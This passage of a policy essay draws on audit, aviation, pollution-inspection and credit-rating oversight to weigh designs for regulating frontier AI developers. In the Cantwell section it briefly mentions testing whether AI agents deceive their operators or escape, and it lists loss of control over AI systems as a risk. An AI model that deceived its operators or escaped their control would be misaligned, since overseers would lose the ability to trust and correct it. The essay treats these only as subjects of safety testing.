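- **Standards.** The PCAOB writes the rules for these audits. The institute still writes those for audits of most private companies.
- **Inspection.** It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and those with fewer at least every three years.
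- **Discipline.** It can demand documents and testimony from registered firms, fine them and bar them from auditing listed companies.

A PCAOB penalty does not take effect while the SEC reviews an appeal, a rule more favorable to auditors than FINRA's is to brokers. But the SEC can increase a PCAOB penalty, while it can only reduce one from FINRA. The PCAOB gains nothing from imposing fines, because the money funds scholarships for accounting students.

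Private firms still do the audits, and their clients still choose and pay them. Congress moved that choice from a company's managers to a committee of its independent directors. It also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand it over to a colleague after five years.

The PCAOB's legal form weakens Thomas's argument about government salaries. Ryan (2026) points out in *Quasi-Governmental Prosecution After Jarkesy* that bodies like the PCAOB are not bound by federal pay scales. Congress could therefore create an AI inspector that pays market salaries without giving developers any seats on its board.

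### What an inspection covers and what stays secret

PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) covers parts of 64 of the firm's audits. Inspectors chose 48 because of their risk and 12 at random, and a team studying special topics chose the other four. In eight audits, all from the risk-based group, inspectors found what the PCAOB calls a Part I.A deficiency, meaning that KPMG had given its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

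A deficiency does not mean the company's accounts were wrong, and inspectors did not establish that KPMG's opinion was wrong in any of the eight cases. Inspectors work mainly from the auditor's files, without direct access to the company's books. The deficiency rate is also a poor measure of the quality of a firm's average audit, because inspectors deliberately pick difficult ones.

The public report identifies clients only by a letter and an industry. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret for 12 months, and the PCAOB can publish them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. On September 1, 2026, for example, the PCAOB (2026) released such findings from two older reports. The threat of publication gives firms a reason to fix problems, but investors may never learn that a firm had serious weaknesses.

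### Does inspection improve audits?

The best evidence on whether PCAOB inspections improve audits comes from foreign auditors. Foreign companies listed in the United States often keep an auditor from their home country, which must register with the PCAOB. Some governments, including China's and for years several in Europe, refused to admit its inspectors. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares auditors in countries that admitted inspectors with those in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began, which makes it less likely that national differences explain the result.

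China agreed to inspections in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove its companies from US exchanges. PCAOB inspectors then examined eight audits by two firms in mainland China and Hong Kong and found serious deficiencies in seven. The sample is tiny, but the result fits Lamoreaux's. The episode is also encouraging for anyone who wants to inspect foreign AI developers, because a reluctant government cooperated to keep its companies' access to the US market.

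In a 2017 paper, Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox compared American auditors with one another and over time to see how they responded when inspectors found more faults in their work on clients' financial controls. Those auditors then judged more clients' controls inadequate, including those of more clients whose accounts did contain errors. They also charged more, presumably because they were doing more work. DeFond and Lennox's 2011 paper found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and that they tended to be worse than those that stayed, so inspection probably improved auditing partly by driving out bad firms.

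These studies use indirect measures because nobody can observe audit quality directly. Sarbanes-Oxley also made chief executives certify their accounts and required audits of large companies' financial controls, so not every improvement since 2002 is due to the PCAOB. But Lamoreaux's comparison is hard to explain without some effect from inspection.

### The latest results and the doubts about them

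*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the six largest firms. The first four, known as the Big Four, together audit about 80% of the US stock market by value.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
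| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) is skeptical. The Big Four's combined rate fell from 20% to 8% in a year, and the post puts the odds of so large a drop happening by chance at one in 14,000. The four reports are dated across nine weeks, whereas all four had the same date the year before. One possible explanation is that some firms persuaded the PCAOB's new board to remove findings its staff had proposed. Firms can challenge a draft report before the board and then the SEC, and the law keeps the process secret.

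Some of the improvement is probably real. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) quotes acting chairman George Botic, who reported lower deficiency rates in September 2025, months before the new board took office. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, and they presumably have less political influence than the Big Four. But the PCAOB warns against comparing years, because inspectors look at a different mix of audits each year. Outsiders could settle the question if they could compare the draft reports with the final ones. An AI law should therefore require the supervisor to publish any finding it drops and explain why.

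KPMG once improved its inspection results by cheating. In 2014, inspectors found serious deficiencies in more than half of the KPMG audits they examined. The next year KPMG hired a PCAOB inspector, Brian Sweet, who brought a confidential list of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Another PCAOB employee, who wanted a job at KPMG, leaked later lists. KPMG staff used the lists to review the chosen audits and improve the files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG reported the leak in 2017, and in 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million over the leak and cheating on internal training exams. Courts later threw out the criminal convictions in the leak case, after an appeals court ruled in a different case that a regulator's confidential plans are not property under the fraud laws.

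An evaluator who moved to an AI lab could bring the secret tests Hassabis wants with them, as Sweet brought the list. An AI body would need a waiting period before its staff could join a developer, and a law that clearly makes leaking its tests a crime.

### The PCAOB in late 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC, but the Senate removed that provision. The Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB*, by a former member of the board, argues for the move. The PCAOB's budget grew by 40% between 2022 and 2025, and about 27% of its enforcement orders over roughly the same period concerned minor matters such as late forms. *Reforming PCAOB* also objects that inspectors found more deficiencies even as fewer companies had to correct their accounts.

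The point about minor cases is fair. The argument about corrected accounts is weaker, because inspections may be one reason fewer accounts are corrected, and deficiency rates have since fallen. The budget is also less free of control than the article suggests, because the SEC has to approve it and has recently forced it down. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports that the new budget, which is about 12% below the 2025 budget, is still awaiting that approval.

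The SEC has also replaced every board member except Botic. Demetrios Logothetis became chairman in February 2026, and the last new member, Kyle Hauptman, joined in August, according to *PCAOB swears in new board member* (Hagy, 2026). Later that month, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the PCAOB would close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

Some changes point toward stricter oversight. In November the PCAOB moved to strip 97 firms of their registration, the most it has ever removed at once (O'Bannon, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*, 2026). A new standard for firms' quality controls takes effect on December 15, although the PCAOB amended it first. Logothetis also wants a permanent inspection program for auditors of brokerages, who have been under a temporary one since 2011. It is badly needed, since inspectors found faults in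 66% of the brokerage audits they picked in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

The five-year strategy the board adopted in November is more worrying because it directs enforcement toward misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. Many bad audits cause no damage because the client happened to be honest, and a regulator prevents the next Enron by punishing those audits. Under the same policy, an AI regulator would ignore a careless safety test until a model had hurt someone.

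### The lesson for AI

Writers who apply this history to AI mostly want to keep private testers but stop them from supervising themselves. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Colleen Honigsberg and colleagues, examines auditing in finance and other fields and proposes a board to oversee AI auditors. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. Such records matter because a financial auditor can check invoices and bank statements that date from the transactions, while an AI auditor may have to rely on a developer's later account of how it trained and tested a model.

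The FRONTIER Act's licensing of verifiers already follows much of the audit model. The White House accord is closer to auditing before 1977, when no outside body inspected auditors' work.

The history supports this lesson on supervision fairly well. Peer reviewers passed Andersen, and when the Board tried to investigate, the profession cut off its funding. Inspectors outside the profession's control then seem to have improved audits. But auditing had some advantages that AI lacks.

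When the PCAOB opened, it adopted the institute's existing auditing standards and revised them over many years. Accountants broadly agreed on what accurate accounts were, and an auditor could confirm a bank balance by asking the bank. An AI inspector would have no comparable standards to adopt. It could check that a verifier had followed its own method, but not whether the method would detect a model that could help someone build a weapon.

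Audit inspections are also slow. The 2025 inspections mostly covered accounts for 2024, and the results came out in August 2026. After a similar delay, a frontier model might be obsolete, or its weights might have been public for a year. A company can correct its accounts after a bad audit, but nobody can recall published weights. For at least the most capable models, an AI supervisor would have to check a verifier's work before the model is released.

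The PCAOB's funding would be harder to copy than it looks. About 8,400 listed companies share the cost, and few of them care much about how strictly the PCAOB treats auditors. If an AI body charged its verifiers' clients, the cost would fall on a handful of developers, all of which would care a great deal about how strictly it treated verifiers. A compulsory fee would still prevent a repeat of May 2000, and Thomas's levy on computing power would spread the cost more widely.

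Congress protected the PCAOB from auditors much better than from politicians. In 2002 the SEC split along party lines over the PCAOB's first chairman, William Webster, as PBS (2002) reported. The two Democratic commissioners wanted John Biggs, a member of the old Oversight Board who they thought would be tougher. Webster resigned within three weeks, after news that he had led the audit committee of a company accused of fraud. Since 2017 three SEC chairmen, appointed by presidents of both parties, have each replaced most or all of the board. The first was Jay Clayton, who now chairs the AI accord's task force. A developer with friends in the White House might not need influence over an AI inspector built this way, because it could ask the administration to replace its board.

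## The case for a public regulator that decides for itself

The PCAOB is legally private, but a public agency appoints its board. Supporters of a public AI regulator would go further and put a government agency in charge. Private experts could still test models and advise on standards, but only the government could make a binding rule or keep a model off the market.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), proposed a strict version of this approach in August. Government examiners would test models and inspect each developer's safety practices from the start. They would judge whether the developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. Accredited private verifiers might help later, but the government "alone imposes every binding consequence".

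The best argument for a public regulator is that blocking a model is only partly a technical decision. Testers can estimate how much a model would help someone build a weapon, but someone must then decide whether its benefits justify the risk. Most people who would suffer from a mistake are neither the developer's customers nor its shareholders. They can vote out a government that decides badly, but they have no say over an SRO's board. The government also holds the classified intelligence that some tests require. And if a supervisor must be able to overrule an SRO on a dangerous model, it needs the expertise to judge the model itself, so the SRO's decision may only add delay.

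### Who could stop a release

In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares frontier models to airplanes, which can kill many people if badly designed. Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency laws, because rules written too early might have missed the real dangers. Amodei thinks the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, removed that reason for waiting.

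Amodei would require outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. Its power would be limited to those four risks, and the law would include protections against political favoritism.

Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs and can ground planes. The proposal resembles the FAA more in its power to block than in its testing, which Amodei would let either an agency or government-authorized private bodies carry out. Anthropic's later draft bill moved further from the FAA by letting evaluators vouch for their own competence.

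OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) would make CAISI a permanent agency and eventually require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

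The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that this requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. The weakness is serious, because an administration or Congress that disliked the evaluations could make them optional in practice by keeping CAISI small. The think tank also warns against overriding state laws, as OpenAI wants, before the federal tests exist.

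OpenAI's plan therefore has a public tester but no public regulator that decides for itself. Sam Altman has been bolder about international rules. Axios reports that he wants a US-led forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models as leverage.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on October 7. She proposed that NIST write enforceable standards and that developers not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets them (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Earlier in the year, she had co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards.

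Government and outside experts would also test models continuously. A committee aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) suggested leaving tests for nuclear and biological weapons risks to people with national security expertise, while third parties could test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape. That division is sensible, but the framework has no legislative text and leaves open how it would be enforced and who would choose the auditor. If the developer chose, a private firm of its choice would in effect decide whether the model could go on sale.

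| | Amodei | OpenAI | Cantwell | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards? | Unclear | CAISI | NIST | Federal government |
| Who tests? | An agency or authorized private bodies | CAISI, plus certified assessors | Government and third parties | Government, perhaps with private verifiers later |
| Who can stop a release? | Government | Nobody | Unclear, but a model must pass an audit first | Government |

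The plans also differ on state law. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute response to Cantwell, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework is worth having only if it overrides state rules. OpenAI agrees where catastrophic risks are concerned. Overriding state rules could leave the public with less protection than before if the federal agency had no power to block a model.

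### The lesson from financial crises

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, makes the historical case for public control. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official now at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, says SROs could be a small part of a system led by public agencies. Steele mainly worries that a badly designed system would lock in the advantages of a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, argues that workers and civil society also need a say. An SRO's public governors might give them some of that, but the industry could help choose those governors, as in Thomas's plan.

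The history of SROs mostly supports Steele. Congress expanded the SEC's backup role in 1975 because self-regulation had left gaps. The Cato Institute agrees about the gaps but draws the opposite lesson, that private AI bodies should have no governmental powers.

The 2008 crisis is a more complicated example. From 2004 the SEC supervised the five largest US investment banks under a voluntary program. By late September 2008 Lehman Brothers had failed, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had needed buyers, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the program and said "voluntary regulation does not work".

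That is a good argument against relying on the White House accord, which developers can also leave. It is a weaker argument for public regulators over private ones, because the SEC, a public agency, ran the program. Washington Mutual, the largest bank ever to fail in the United States, was under compulsory public supervision when it collapsed that same week. The crisis shows the danger of letting firms opt out, but not that a government agency will be strict.

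### How the FAA relies on Boeing's employees

The FAA delegates most of its certification work. Federal law has long let it assign inspections and findings to qualified private individuals, many of whom work for the manufacturer whose aircraft they assess. For decades the FAA appointed these engineers individually, and they dealt directly with FAA specialists.

In 2005 the FAA adopted Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a company select and manage a whole unit of such employees. Boeing received its authorization in 2009. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

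The process works like this:

1. The manufacturer proposes plans for showing that each part of a new design meets the safety rules.
2. The FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to delegate.
3. For a delegated plan, employees in the manufacturer's unit check the tests and analyses and make the finding on the FAA's behalf.
4. The FAA oversees the unit and issues the certificate for the design.

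The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 plans for the Boeing 737 MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79. In October 2018, about three weeks before the first MAX crashed, Congress passed a law to expand the use of delegation.

### What the 737 MAX inquiries found

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not understand the change.

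An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who did the FAA's work, and it found that the FAA had too few specialists to oversee them.

The House Transportation Committee reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

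The committee also criticized FAA managers for overruling the agency's experts on other safety questions after Boeing objected. The FAA made its worst decision after the Lion Air crash, when it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It had already sent pilots emergency instructions when it estimated in December 2018 that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA grounded the plane three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

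Delegation explains why the FAA missed the problem before the plane entered service, but not why it let the plane keep flying. By then the agency knew about the danger and had the power Amodei wants regulators to have over AI. An AI regulator could similarly find a dangerous flaw in a popular model and wait for the developer's patch because a ban would disrupt millions of users.

Some blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and that the FAA should keep it. The safety record gives that view some support, since US passenger airlines had gone more than a decade without a major crash while relying on delegated work. Once the FAA did ground the MAX, it kept Boeing's best-selling plane out of service for 20 months, which would have been hard for a certifier that needed Boeing's fees.

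Ending delegation would also have been expensive. In March 2019 the acting head of the FAA, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that it would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

Congress kept the system and tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees whom a large manufacturer picks for its unit, and managers who interfere with them face fines. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating findings on critical design features.

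These rules do not make up for too little inspection. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. The FAA's head, Michael Whitaker, later told the Senate that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on checking paperwork.

A public AI regulator with too few experts would probably also ask developers' employees to do part of its work. In that case, it should adopt the 2020 reforms from the start, especially the duty to disclose and the protection of employees from their managers. An agency with enough staff of its own would need to delegate less, and with about five leading labs to oversee, it would need far fewer people than the FAA.

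### Could an agency have private-sector pay and speed?

Supporters of a private body doubt that the government could hire those people. In the Washington Examiner, Hoefer also points to slow federal rulemaking and annual appropriations. Thomas says Congress has never freed a direct regulator from all of these constraints. That may be true, but Congress has lifted each one for at least one regulator.

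Pay is the hardest part. Bank regulators set their own pay scales, and in 2002, because the SEC was losing staff, Congress let it pay more than ordinary civil-service rates. These agencies still pay far less than the $1 million a year Thomas cites for a good AI engineer. But Congress does let some public employees earn that much, contrary to Thomas's claim. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that sells electricity, has paid its chief executives several million dollars a year.

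Such salaries attract political attacks. In August 2020 President Trump fired the authority's chairman and demanded a chief executive who would work for no more than $500,000. A regulator might have even more trouble defending high pay, since it would have no electricity sales to point to. But a hundred engineers at $1 million each would cost only $100 million a year, about 6% of FINRA's operating revenue.

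OpenAI suggests a cheaper option. CAISI would get flexible hiring rules like those of CHIPS for America, the federal semiconductor subsidy program, and experts would join the government temporarily. This would bring in recent knowledge, but an engineer who expects to return to a lab has a reason not to offend it.

Slow rulemaking is easier to fix. In 1984 Congress made an exception to ordinary rulemaking for the Drug Enforcement Administration, allowing it to temporarily ban a new drug by order after 30 days' notice, although Thomas says Congress does not make such exceptions for particular agencies. Chemists who alter a banned drug's formula create much the same problem for regulators as developers who release a new model.

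The FAA can also act quickly. It can write special conditions for one aircraft design when the general rules don't cover a new feature, and it can issue emergency safety orders without waiting for public comment. It sent pilots its MCAS instructions nine days after the Lion Air crash. An AI agency with similar powers could respond to a new danger at least as fast as an SRO that needed its supervisor's approval.

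Congress can also free an agency from the annual budget process, as it has done for the bank regulators. Extra money can speed up reviews. After drug companies began paying the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees for reviews in 1992, typical review times fell from about two years to one. The FDA accepted performance deadlines in return, but a drug stays off the market if the agency misses one, whereas OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release its model if the review were late.

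Congress can still cut permanent funding. In 2025 it reduced the maximum that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by nearly half. Gadinis (2026) also argues, in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, that the White House would control the agency, an objection that better pay and funding would not address.

Fees can also give a large firm influence over a public regulator. Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the revenue of its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which competed with other bank regulators for firms to oversee. Congress abolished the office after the crisis. An AI agency funded by fees from about five developers would depend even more on each one, unless Congress funded it with Thomas's levy on computing power instead.

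## Whether firms that choose and pay their certifier get lenient verdicts

Supporters of a single AI oversight body and supporters of several disagree about how a certifier behaves when its client can switch to another. The Cato Institute concedes that developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, but expects cross-audits and a federal minimum standard to limit the harm. Ball, Hadfield and Clark rely mainly on certifiers' fear of losing their licenses.

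The argument for a single body fits the opposite prediction, that a certifier will be lenient with a client it could lose. Thomas does not say this explicitly, but under the July design developers have no other body to switch to, and no single developer has much influence over the body's funding.

PIP paid TÜV Rheinland, hospitals pay their accreditors and Enron paid Arthur Andersen. These cases fit the second prediction, but they cannot show what the same certifiers would have done if someone else had chosen and paid them. To find that out, researchers have to compare firms that choose their certifier with similar firms that do not.

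### The Gujarat trial

The best comparison comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of its highly polluting factories have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in their wastewater and smoke, and reports to the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from keeping a client for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

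Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For a randomly chosen half, they changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A common pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
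3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the researchers also re-checked a sample of those plants without warning the auditors.

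Auditors chosen by the plants hid a lot of pollution. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of their particle readings were just under the limit. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The four changes together cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting better auditors.

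Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The likely reason is that the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so honest audits gave only those plants a strong reason to pollute less.

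The trial cannot show which change made auditors more accurate, because every plant in the reformed group got all the changes at once, including a near doubling of the auditors' usual fee. There were too few plants to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues offer two clues, though neither comes from a randomized comparison. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, and auditors whose work had recently been re-checked became more accurate even at plants that still paid them.

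They argue that higher fees, re-checks and random assignment are all needed together. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and report no more accurately. Even with re-checks, auditors known for leniency would still attract clients if firms could choose among them.

The trial supports the prediction that certifiers go easy on clients who choose and pay them, but it does not show that there should be only one certifier. The dozens of audit firms that took part became more honest while they still had rivals.

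### Car inspections in New York and Chile

Many governments let private garages decide whether cars meet emissions standards. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations must compete in other ways. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Most stations also sell repairs, so losing a customer can mean losing repair income.

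Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, which means it let through about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles did not become more lenient when there were other stations nearby. The link between competition and leniency is therefore fairly convincing, but the effect is small enough that supporters of having several certifiers could reasonably cite the study too.

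Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, suggest that the effect was small because New York's stations already had many rivals, so one more made little difference. In Chile, about half of the local markets outside Santiago have a single inspection company, and the government decides when to let in another. It added competitors in 13 markets between 2015 and 2024, so the researchers could follow the same cars at the same stations before and after a competitor entered.

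When a rival entered, the established company's pass rate for older cars rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected half as many polluting cars. Pass rates rose most when a monopoly gained its first competitor. They began to rise at least six months before the new station opened, apparently because companies wanted a reputation for easy tests before customers had a choice.

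Chilean stations may not repair cars, so they were not passing cars to win repair work. Supervision was also strict by most standards. Inspectors visited stations every week without warning, most stations sent their results to the government electronically, and a company could lose its concession for cheating. In ten years, the ministry ended three concessions because the companies had issued certificates without inspecting the vehicles. This suggests that the threat of losing a license is not enough to prevent lenient inspections.

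Barahona and colleagues also found that fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% after a rival entered, which suggests that the extra cars that passed should have failed, rather than that the monopolies had been too strict. An increase that large is hard to believe, since only about one older car in 20 went from failing to passing. The government added stations mainly where the number of cars was growing, and that growth probably explains some of the extra pollution. The results on pass rates are more reliable, because they compare each car with itself.

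Barahona and colleagues recommend auctioning each local market as a concession to a single company. If that is politically impossible, they would assign each driver to a station and charge a tax for switching.

A FINRA for AI would differ from Chile's inspection monopolies because frontier developers would help elect their regulator's board. A Chilean driver has no influence over the local inspection company, and the government can give the concession to someone else when it expires. A single body would stop developers from shopping for a certifier, but they could still capture it, as Nasdaq's dealers captured NASD even though they couldn't choose another regulator.

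### Credit ratings

Companies that sell bonds pay an agency to rate how likely they are to repay. For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared industries in which Fitch gained different amounts of business. As Fitch's share rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and the ratings became less informative. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high.

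Becker and Milbourn tested whether defaults were harder to predict anyway in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, and found that companies' accounts predicted default just as well there. But in a 2015 paper, Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang found no evidence that competition inflated ratings once they allowed for other differences between industries. The result on Fitch is therefore weaker evidence than the trial in Gujarat or the inspections in Chile.

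Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...*, found that S&P's ratings of a company responded more to changes in the company's credit risk after Egan-Jones began to cover it. Egan-Jones was a small agency that sold its ratings to investors rather than to the companies it rated. It chose which companies to cover and when, so some of the improvement might have happened without it. But the result makes sense, because S&P could not win clients back from Egan-Jones by being lenient, and a tougher rating from Egan-Jones could embarrass S&P.

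Fitch and Egan-Jones both added competition, but only Fitch competed for fees from the companies it rated. A second evaluator is therefore more likely to help if the AI developer neither chooses nor pays it.

Having investors pay for ratings does not fully prevent leniency, though. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid high interest. Some investors must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they also gain from a generous rating. An AI certifier paid by banks or hospitals could face similar pressure to be lenient if its customers needed certified models and wanted the newest ones.

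Egan-Jones has since become a major rater of private credit (loans made outside banks and public markets). Bloomberg's *A New Ratings Game* (2025) reports that the firm rated more than 3,000 investments in 2024 with about 20 analysts, or about three a week for each analyst.

### What a certifier stands to lose

An example with invented figures shows why a license may not be enough to keep a certifier strict. A certifier has five clients, each bringing it $10 million a year in profit, and suspects that one client's model is dangerous. A thorough test would cost an extra $2 million and confirm the danger, and the client would then leave. If the certifier instead passes the model after a superficial test, there is a 2% chance that the supervisor finds out and revokes its license, in which case it would lose all five clients.

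Counting one year of income, strictness costs the certifier $12 million. Leniency costs it 2% of $50 million, or $1 million. The three main remedies from Gujarat change the sum as follows, assuming that re-checks raise the chance of losing the license to 20%:

| Arrangement | Cost of being strict | Expected cost of being lenient | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays | $12 million | $1 million | Lenient |
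| Client chooses, common pool pays | $12 million | $1 million | Lenient |
| Client chooses and pays, with re-checks | $12 million | $10 million | Lenient |
| Random assignment, common pool pays | $2 million | $1 million | Lenient |
| Random assignment, common pool pays, with re-checks | $2 million | $10 million | Strict |

Pooling fees does not remove the pressure to be lenient if firms still choose their certifier, because a firm that leaves takes its share of the pool to another certifier. Pooling helps once the supervisor assigns certifiers, because a firm that paid its assigned certifier directly could still haggle over the bill or delay payment.

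The result in the fourth row depends heavily on the figures. If the certifier counted five years of income instead of one, random assignment and pooled fees would be enough without re-checks ($2 million against $5 million). Re-checks without random assignment would still not quite be enough ($52 million against $50 million).

Clients cannot leave a single permanent body, so being strict costs it only the $2 million for the test. But if the supervisor cannot realistically replace the body, it faces almost no penalty for leniency. It has little reason to favor any one developer, but also little reason to do the extra work. It would need re-checks as much as competing certifiers would, along with some penalty short of abolition, such as dismissing its managers.

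### Why credit rating kept its payment model

Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top grades to bundles of mortgages that later collapsed. In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a measure similar to the Gujarat reform. The amendment, by Al Franken and Roger Wicker, called for a board to assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind, so that banks could no longer pick the most generous one.

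The final Dodd-Frank Act weakened the plan. It required the SEC to study the problem for two years. The SEC then had to set up an assignment system only if it judged one necessary or appropriate, and it could choose a better alternative. The SEC published its study in December 2012, held a public discussion in 2013 and never adopted an assignment rule.

Some of the objections were reasonable. Investors might have read an assigned agency's rating as a government endorsement, and a board that wanted to reward accuracy would have had to wait years for enough defaults to judge it. But the plan's larger problem was that hardly anyone with influence wanted strict ratings. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the line "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends" from an internal Moody's presentation from 2007. Issuers wanted high ratings,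 and investors did not want downgrades of bonds they already owned.

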